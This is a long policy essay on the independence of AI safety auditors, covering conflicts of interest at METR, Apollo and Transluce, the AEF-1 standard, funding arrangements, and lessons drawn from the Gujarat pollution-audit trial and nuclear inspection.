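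People also move to the companies. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and later worked at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025.

Some ties between auditors and AI companies are unavoidable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, or nobody can audit that role. Few people have trained a leading model, and most of them learned how at one of the companies an auditor would examine. A former employee also knows where problems tend to be, and may have left because of them.

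An auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI is more worrying than one who used to work there, because the hope of a job is a clear reason to please the company during the assessment. A former employee may feel loyal, bitter or neither.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard addresses such conflicts by setting minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and colleagues wrote the standard and updated it on 4 December 2025. The forum cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters, and staff of all three helped write the standard.

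The parts that bear most directly on conflicts of interest are these:

| Section | Subject | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Control | The company that provides the system did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| 2.4 | Disclosure | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| 2.4(3) | Ownership | The evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in it |
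| 2.4(5) | Employment | The evaluator reports whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor |

Evaluators record their answers in a checklist. The question about employment covers only current jobs, so it doesn't create a cooling-off period, a compulsory gap between working for one side and working for the other. Someone could leave OpenAI on a Friday, start evaluating it the following Monday and truthfully answer no.

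### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman published his first post on 28 November. The only reply he reports came from people involved in the Forum, who pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the standard as full of loopholes.

Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example. A brother and sister found an AI company. The brother gives her his shares, leaves and sets up an organisation to evaluate AI. While he is assessing his old company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares. He writes a glowing report because he worries that anything less would lose him both the job and any future access. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

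He seems to be right about the prompts. But the general wording of section 2.4 covers potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and both the job offer and the sister's shares clearly qualify. An evaluator who followed that wording would have to disclose them, while one who answered only the checklist questions could do so truthfully and mention neither. Other fields deal with this by asking about a fixed period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

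Bak-Coleman also cites a real case, METR's assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than the employment question required. Disclosure worked here, although METR could have gone further by taking the evaluator off the assessment.

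Tom Cunningham's case is better evidence of a gap in disclosure. He left OpenAI for METR, and the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others, credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Similarly, Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o, then co-wrote Transluce's mental-health study, which tested that model. Neither case shows that anyone changed a result, but a medical journal would expect authors to declare such ties, and a line in the checklist would have been enough.

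Another criticism is that section 2.2, as worded, rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by a competitor that would like the report to be damning. Goodfire is now embedded at OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor often has very little.

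He is right about the text of AEF-1, but the Forum's September letter is stricter. Under the letter, AI companies in general, including competitors, should not own or govern an embedded evaluator. The Forum could close this gap by adding the letter's wording to the standard.

Bak-Coleman's fourth objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. No standard that binds only evaluators can, because it can't make a company invite them back. The letter's protections against lawsuits and lost funding wouldn't either. His last objection is to donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

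Some of his complaints are weaker. He compares AEF-1's 19 pages unfavourably with the one-page policy used by medical editors, but length alone is hardly a fault. He also calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but his examples show ties that evaluators handled loosely, which doesn't establish capture. He would probably reply that this misses his point, since he argues that the structure is the problem, whatever the individuals intend, and that the public has to be able to trust it.

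### How other policies treat a job offer

The evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job is a useful test case for the other rules. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, requires staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict. METR must then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a much better test than asking about simultaneous employment, because it covers siblings, friends and job offers without listing them. Its weakness is that METR decides what the reasonable outsider would think, and many would surely have less trust in an evaluator who was hoping to be hired.

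Apollo Research bars anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Recusal of this kind is stronger than disclosure, but someone has to decide whether a possible job there counts as a financial interest.

Transluce's terms with OpenAI mostly protect Transluce as an organisation, and wouldn't stop a researcher from softening a paragraph to please a future employer. OpenAI's protocols cover individuals through conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI does the screening, and its interests differ from those of the audit's readers. It would worry about an evaluator who was about to join Anthropic, and perhaps less about one who wanted to join OpenAI.

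### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI first said that three researchers it had dismissed had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety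 concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during it. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. By their account, he kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

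Wang's case had less to do with outsiders. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

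Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak may have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that his managers thought was clear. OpenAI is entitled to discipline staff who give away secrets, and a company that couldn't would let in fewer auditors. But OpenAI hasn't published which rule it thinks he broke, so other employees can't learn from his case what to avoid.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could affect future audits, though they came too late to affect METR's report on Hugging Face, which was published in late August. An engineer who gets a question from an evaluator now knows that the last person whose job was to answer such questions was dismissed, and that he says it was for how he answered them. The safest response is to say as little as possible. An auditor might never notice, because a guarded answer looks much like the answer of someone who doesn't know.

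Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo does some of this, and probably makes the approved contacts safer. It does not help employees who want to speak to an evaluator in private, who are the most likely to worry about dismissal.

### Friendship and distance

Capture happens when an auditor comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the company it audits. Chiodo thinks that embedding auditors in a company makes this likely, and Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it difficult to criticise people who are almost their friends.

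One objection to auditors keeping away from a company's staff is that they wouldn't learn much. Chiodo accepts this, since he wants auditors to have access to people above all. The groups that tested chatbots on voting rules had no relationships with company staff to protect, but they also couldn't settle the companies' objections.

At least one case suggests that an auditor can have close access to a company and still criticise it. During its work at Anthropic, METR read a private version of the company's August risk report along with extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said so in public. An outsider with only the published report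 would have had much less evidence for this disagreement. The disagreement was mild, though, because METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to the company. We also can't learn from this case about criticisms an evaluator decided not to write down.

Embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants, where they work among the operator's staff every day. Several rules protect them from the pressures that AI evaluators face:

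- The operator must give them immediate access, equivalent to that of a regular plant employee, and must not spread the word that an inspector has arrived.
- An inspector normally spends no more than seven years at one plant.
- NRC rules restrict ownership of shares in nuclear companies, and federal law requires an official who is negotiating a job with a company to stay out of matters that affect it.
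- The operator may not punish a worker for giving the NRC safety information.

An evaluator could adopt the rule on job talks immediately. The rule would have required the person who was talking to Anthropic about a job to leave the assessment, stop the talks or get a waiver. An AI company could promise not to punish staff who speak to evaluators, but without a law, staff would have to rely on the company's word.

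Rotating evaluators would do less good. The NRC's seven-year limit is far longer than Transluce's six weeks or Apollo's four months, and people in AI safety often know each other before an assessment starts. Apollo's team has gone into a company where one of Apollo's founding members used to work, and limiting the length of the visit would not remove that connection. Moving evaluators quickly between rival companies would also increase the risk that they carry secrets from one to another. The NRC has many inspectors, and its reactors change little from year to year, while AI has few qualified evaluators and a new model every few months.

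The nuclear rules give inspectors a right to enter plants, but they don't guarantee a good inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though resident inspectors were assigned to the plant. The NRC's own review blamed the agency for failing to follow up on warning signs, so lack of access was not the problem. The inspectors kept their right to enter after this embarrassing discovery, and would have kept it if they had made the discovery themselves, but Apollo has no such right at OpenAI.

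## Who pays for the audits, and does the payer change the findings?

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage runs, announced that it had tested one of Google's Gemini models. When someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for the work, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of AI models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Other specialist evaluators have made compromises too. Some charge the companies they test, and most of the others depend on donors, who may have invested in the same companies.

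### Where the money comes from

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with cash, free use of its models, or both, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment, but Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve proper pay, as in older industries, at least until somebody develops a better system.

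| | Where its income comes from | What it takes from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Free use of models, but no cash |
| Apollo Research | Fees, private investors and some philanthropy | Fees at market rates, but no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| Transluce | Mostly donations; about 20% earned | No payment for the OpenAI pilot, but free computing and office space |
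| AVERI | Donations | Free use of models from six companies, but no cash |

Free use of models is worth a lot to an evaluator. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that auditors with more computing power and data can test more extensively and be more confident in their findings. A company that gives an evaluator few credits may therefore get a weaker audit, even if it never interferes with the report. METR describes its free allowance as "significant" and also uses it for research and engineering, so losing it would make METR's everyday work more expensive. A donor could pay for computing instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* records that the foundation Coefficient Giving gave the research group $600,000 for this purpose in July 2026.

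Selling other services creates a different problem. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but also has a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explains that it could not meet demand for its work as a non-profit and had raised money from private investors to build software for monitoring AI agents. It is first seeking customers among companies that lead in developing or using such agents, so a company might buy Apollo's software while Apollo is evaluating that company's models. Apollo's ban on outside grants and investments wouldn't cover such a sale. Apollo has tried to protect its purpose by reserving board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

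Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict on a much larger scale, since it audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company in consulting fees. Apollo's software business is new, and there is no sign that it has affected an evaluation, but the risk will grow if the software succeeds.

Transluce also makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. More than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In an appeal for donations from around the end of 2025, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and said it hoped to turn its earned income into a sustainable business. It wanted donations partly so that it could keep doing public-interest work even when other work would pay more.

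AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have no contracts with the platforms they investigate, and have campaigned against relying on auditors who do. In AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, the two groups criticise the EU's rule that the largest platforms must arrange and pay for their own yearly audits. They expected most of this work to go to the big accounting firms, which might try to please their clients to keep lucrative contracts. They asked the European Commission to ensure that non-profit auditors could get funding that didn't depend on what platforms wanted to buy.

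Membership fees are one way to fund audits. Consumer Reports, an American consumer association, buys the products it tests and gets much of its income from the people who read the results. Fees could also fund tests of whether chatbots give bad medical advice, because members use chatbots. It would probably be harder to persuade them to pay for six months of research on a training run.

### Donors who have invested in AI

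METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that it can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. In an earlier post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was at the time open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

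The current rule covers employees but not investors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. METR also lists Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, as a supporter. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo while Apollo was still a non-profit.

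Bak-Coleman thinks the public can't be expected to trust this arrangement. He asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell had funded a charity that set up the organisations checking those companies. He anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That reply is only partly convincing, because although the donor no longer profits personally, the charity still has more to give away when the AI company does well.

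Still, it isn't obvious what such a donor would want an evaluator to say. Someone with shares in Anthropic might prefer a favourable report on Anthropic and a critical one on OpenAI. Many of these donors also say they are worried about AI, and may have given because they want to hear bad news. Bak-Coleman gives no example of a donor changing a finding. METR mildly disagreed in public with Anthropic over its warning threshold, which at least shows that METR was willing to contradict a company in which some of its supporters had invested.

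Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators ask. A foundation worried about losing control of AI will fund tests for scheming, and an evaluator can run those tests honestly while nobody pays for a study of hiring software. Dependence on one donor makes this worse. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, which is not mainly an auditor, about $34.6 million between April 2025 and October 2026. METR lists many more supporters but not how much each gave, so readers can't tell whether it could afford to lose the largest.

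### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether the payer changes the findings comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran with the Gujarat state pollution regulator.

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed an environmental audit every year. In the part of the system that the trial covered, each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

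Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

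- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

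Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors had reported with what the plants were actually emitting.

| Readings | Over the limit according to the back-checks | Over the limit according to the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in smoke, old system | 59% | 7% |
| All pollutants, old system | 44% | 16% |
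| All pollutants, new system | 39% | 33% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings across all pollutants. The new system cut this by about 80%. Both figures are approximate because they are derived from the trial's regression estimates.

Auditors under the old system also tended to report false readings just below the legal limit. They put 73% of readings for particles in smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. A reading in that range makes a plant appear compliant without being low enough to make the regulator suspicious.

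Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where the plant could no longer choose or pay them and somebody might check their work. A switch to better auditors therefore can't explain the result.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. This difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters and from waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

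The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. When it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70% of the time. It took these steps less than 10% of the time when a plant was over the limit but below one and a half times it. An honest report therefore put a very dirty plant at risk of a severe penalty, but a plant slightly over the limit risked little and had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

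Random assignment, payment from a central fund and back-checks started together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of them would work well alone. If a central fund pays but the plant chooses, the plant can still shop for a lenient auditor. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. With back-checks alone, plants would still hire their own auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient. The evidence for accuracy pay is separate. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for that part.

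### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors already had certificates, time limits and the threat of losing their licences, and many of them still made up results. AI auditing will probably need more than accreditation and a code of conduct if companies choose and pay their auditors. An Illinois law will require large developers to commission their own audits from 2028. The trial also suggests checking whether the fee could cover the work, since a fee too low for a full safety audit is reason to doubt that the auditor did the tests.

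It would be unfair to assume that AI evaluators are as dishonest as the worst auditors in Gujarat, because they publish under their own names in a small field where people read each other's work closely. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with few firms, but they add that recent American history shows it isn't enough.

Back-checks would be much harder to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment as the auditors, and the law set a limit for it. Scheming by an AI model has no agreed unit of measurement, and two honest teams can test the same model and disagree because one wrote better prompts or spent longer testing. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second team's results, it would have reason to use the most conventional tests and avoid any finding the other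 team might miss. A back-checker for METR's assessment of Anthropic would also have needed access to the same confidential evidence as METR.

A second team can check some parts of an AI audit, much as it could check a smokestack reading. It could count how many software flaws a saved version of a model can exploit, or confirm that the company ran the tests it said it ran. AVERI's test of Gemini shows one way to do this securely. The model and the test questions went into a sealed computing environment on Google's servers, where Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. Another evaluator could repeat such a test with new questions that the company had no chance to train for. The method still has gaps, because AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure.

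Random assignment would also need changes for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and any of them could measure smoke. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so it would make no sense to send Apollo's experts on scheming to assess biological weapons. A central body could choose at random among the groups qualified for a particular job, but sometimes only one group may qualify. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as an AI evaluator certainly would.

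In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI company that can ignore an unfavourable report without penalty has less reason to improve, however honest the auditor is.

### A contract against a reputation

Money can give an auditor a reason to play down problems. In a hypothetical case, a small audit firm earns $400,000 a year from one AI developer and expects to keep the contract for three more years. It then finds a serious flaw in the developer's safeguards, and reporting it could put $1.2 million of future work at risk.

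If the firm describes the flaw plainly, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire somebody else. If it plays the flaw down, there is a 5% chance that a leak or an accident will expose it, and it would then lose $3 million of work from other clients. A firm that cared only about money would play down the flaw whenever

$$q \times L < p \times C$$

where $q$ is the chance of exposure, $L$ is the cost of a ruined reputation, $p$ is the chance that honesty loses the contract, and $C$ is what the contract is worth. Here, playing down the flaw has an expected cost of 0.05 × $3 million = $150,000, while honesty has an expected cost of 0.5 × $1.2 million = $600,000. The firm would do better financially to be honest only if the chance of exposure were above 20%.

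Back-checks could raise the chance that a hidden flaw is discovered to, say, 25%. The expected cost of hiding the flaw would then be $750,000, and reporting it would be cheaper. An independent fund could instead choose the auditor. If this cut the chance of losing the work from 50% to 10%, the expected cost of reporting the flaw would be only $120,000, which is less than the expected cost of hiding it even without back-checks. Getting this year's fee in advance would change nothing, because the firm would still worry about losing the next three years' work.

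Real auditors have other motives, including professional pride and a dislike of lying, so many would report the flaw anyway. The calculation also applies to an evaluator that takes no fees. For METR, $C$ would be the value of future access, and a new way of paying METR wouldn't protect that access if the company still decided who got it.

### Who should control the money?

Paying auditors before they report their results is the easiest remedy to adopt, and it stops a company from withholding the fee until it likes the report. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit-rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. But the company still decides whether to hire the auditor again. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of the ratings two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the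 companies plausibly had more business at stake. OpenAI's promise that pay never depends on results is therefore useful, but it doesn't remove the main temptation, which is to please the company in order to win more work.

Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed version in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. When they wrote, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. A single payment of $10 million would cover nearly all of Transluce's $11 million target.

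Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund with advice from both industry and civil society. They would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. A weak point in their plan is that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, would set up the fund and supply the first money. The Forum already has a smaller AI Safety Fund, which supports research on new tests. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, was chosen to administer it, but the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* says the advisory committee would include experts from AI companies. These experts may give good advice, but an audit fund should keep them out of decisions about who audits their employers.

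Another weakness of a voluntary fund is that every assessor would know a company could reduce its contribution or leave if it disliked a report. This would still put pressure on assessors, though less than a direct contract would, because no single assessor would bear the whole loss.

If the law required companies to pay a levy, they couldn't withdraw their funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and a nuclear plant's operator can't get a friendlier inspector by threatening not to pay. The law could also reserve part of the levy for public-interest groups, which might not qualify for a fund that selects for red-teaming experience.

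Control would pass to whoever collects and distributes the levy. A government that wanted its own AI companies to beat foreign competitors could cut the rate or appoint a board that preferred easy questions. Fixing the rate in law and staggering board appointments would make this harder, though a legislature could still change the law.

Governments already pay for some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's supporters, and both METR and Transluce have worked for the EU's AI Office. A government doesn't usually lose money when a report embarrasses an AI company, so in that respect it is a safer funder than the company. But public grants depend on yearly budgets, and officials choose topics that matter to them. Grants would also be awkward for a group like AlgorithmWatch if it wanted to audit welfare or policing software, because the government would be both the funder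 and the subject.

**Philanthropy.** An auditor funded by donations depends on its donors instead of the companies it audits, but this is usually less of a threat to a particular finding. A foundation doesn't normally approve the report, and a company that objects to the report can't stop the donation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and these disclosures could reasonably include donors' large investments in AI. An evaluator could also publish how much each major donor gives and cap each one's share of its budget, as METR once did for donations from AI company employees. However, foundations can change their priorities or lose interest, and a group that audits the same companies every year needs reliable annual funding.

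## Should civil-society groups do this work rather than governments or firms?

A government could test AI models itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, or leave the work to commercial firms. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) argue that the audits companies run or pay for aren't enough without academics and civil society. They don't address how regulators' own audits would fit in. They also count an auditor as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer, so their argument applies much better to AI Forensics than to METR or Apollo.

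### The case for civil society

A company that tests its own product can pick the measure that makes it look fair, and a firm it hires has a reason to accept that choice. Hartmann and colleagues want groups without a client to act as a check on this. Their example is Wirecard, a German payments company that passed several audits although its business was fraudulent. Journalists eventually exposed the fraud. Germany's financial regulator had also missed it and had filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists, so the case is also a reason not to rely on a public body alone. But the journalists had internal company documents, which most outside auditors of AI can't count on getting.

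Outsiders can also challenge the official test. Companies learn to score well on whatever measure a regulator judges them by, whether or not their products get better. When Gender Shades appeared, the American standards agency NIST was already testing face recognition regularly, but its tests didn't measure differences between demographic groups, so a product could do well in them and still work badly for darker-skinned women. Hartmann and colleagues have a similar worry about the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, because industry has far more influence in standards bodies than consumer groups do.

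Standards take years to write, while an outside group can test a new product as soon as it appears. Journalists at Bloomberg generated 5,100 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion and found bias in them, without waiting for anyone to approve their method. Bloomberg is a business, so this is an argument for outsiders in general, but the civil-society group AI Forensics didn't have to wait for approval either when it counted Grok's images.

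Civil-society groups may also know more about the people a system affects. An engineer can calculate whether a welfare system flags one group more often than another, but someone who advises claimants is more likely to know what happens to a family after the system flags it. Hartmann and colleagues suggest workshops, interviews and "bias bounties", which reward users for finding discriminatory behaviour. They add that auditors should hear from affected people directly, not only from the groups that study or support them.

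Hartmann and colleagues doubt that a government auditor can be truly independent when it examines another part of the state. One of their cases is a system that the city of Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud, which journalists found was biased against immigrants.

Supporters of civil-society audits also argue that AI companies and platforms know far more about the public than the public knows about them. Outside audits narrow this gap slightly. But Facebook ended AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project with little more than a meeting, so a small group without legal protection can't do much to balance a company's power.

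Most of the paper's examples are audits that found something. The paper doesn't count the civil-society audits that missed a problem or raised a false alarm, so it is better evidence that these groups can be useful than of how reliable they are.

### Skill and security

Hartmann and colleagues concede that outside groups may lack the skill to examine a system thoroughly. This is less of a problem when they test finished products. A group checking chatbots' answers about voting, for example, mainly needs to know the voting rules. Skill matters a great deal for examining training records, which few people outside AI companies can interpret. A disability group could work with a specialist evaluator, but it would then have to trust its partner on the technical questions.

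A small non-profit is also an easier target for thieves than a large company or a government agency. Hartmann and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements and anonymised data. Neither would stop a hacker from stealing a model's weights, so a small group should examine the weights only on the company's machines. Groups that test public products don't need the weights, so poor security shouldn't keep them from that work.

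### Mandate and advocacy

AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty are unelected, but so are the big accounting firms, and a critical report doesn't force a company to do anything. Being unelected becomes a serious objection if a law lets a private group block a product. In that case, a public authority should appoint the group, and the company should be able to appeal.

Civil-society groups also disagree with one another. When New York City consulted on the final rules for Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, 13 of the 46 comments came from civil-society organisations. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of how the law worked in practice, found that these groups disagreed about whether to revise the law or scrap it. Labour unions were poorly represented, although the law was about hiring. An official who wanted civil-society support for either position could probably have found it.

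Advocacy may affect the findings too. A group that campaigns against face recognition has a reason to choose the measure that makes the technology look worst. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check the result, and that civil-society groups have no interest in damaging their own reputations. The argument about checking is convincing when the product is public, as it was when three teams counted Grok's images. The argument about reputation is weaker, because a campaigning group's supporters may like an alarming number. When an audit relies on confidential access, other people can't repeat it, so a campaigning group shouldn't be the only auditor. It could at least publish its measures before it starts testing.

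### Legal power, liability and false comfort

A civil-society group can't order a company to hand over a model, and Britain set up its own public institute without the legal power to do so. But a legislature can easily give that power to a public body, while it would have to think much harder before giving it to a charity. It could instead give the regulator the power to demand access and let it bring in the charity.

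Auditors can face liability for favourable reports as well as critical ones. Hartmann and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors, which would help a group that a company sues over its criticisms. But if a patients' charity says a medical chatbot is safe and the chatbot then recommends a dangerous dose, an injured patient might sue the charity, which could have very little money and no insurance for this. Complete immunity would be unfair to the patient and would remove one reason to be careful. A law could instead protect honest mistakes but not concealment or gross carelessness. The charity can also reduce the risk by reporting exactly what it tested and never declaring the whole product safe.

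A favourable report could also become an excuse not to regulate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A charity's approval might be especially useful to a company because people tend to trust charities.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has raised the related concern that relying on outside audits shifts responsibility to researchers and affected communities who lack the resources for it. Hartmann and colleagues answer that these audits should exist alongside regulators' audits and proper enforcement. This is right in principle, but a government short of money may still prefer to leave the work to civil-society groups.

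### Public institutes and commercial auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, nearly all American, in fields from aviation to company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain, failures could badly hurt outsiders, companies' claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. They also did more in markets with a few dominant companies. In aviation, officials help to write the tests, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them.

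Stein and colleagues rate auditors on independence, resources, competence and access. They distinguish public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the company, and the company's own staff. Civil society has no category of its own, but they say that including it with the publicly appointed auditors would not change their results much. That category would suit a non-profit working for a regulator, but not AI Forensics, which counted Grok's images without being appointed by anyone.

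The table below applies their four criteria to the auditors working on AI in 2026.

| | Public institute | Commercial auditor hired by the company | Specialist non-profit | Public-interest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Needs no fee from the company, but ministers set its priorities | Wants the company to hire it again | Wants the company to invite it back, and depends on donors | Has no tie to the company, but may have a campaign to support |
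| Resources | Public money, though often slow to hire | Can grow if clients pay | Small teams | Very little money or staff time |
| Competence | Can combine technical and security experts | Strongest on records, security and compliance | Strongest on new tests of models | Strongest on rights and affected people |
| Access | Can get security clearances and sometimes unreleased models | Whatever the contract allows | Unreleased models and some records, by agreement | Mostly the public product |

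A public institute belongs to a government, which may want AI companies to invest in the country. Ministers can also change what it studies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. These are good subjects for an institute whose staff can see secret information, but another organisation will have to test hiring software for discrimination.

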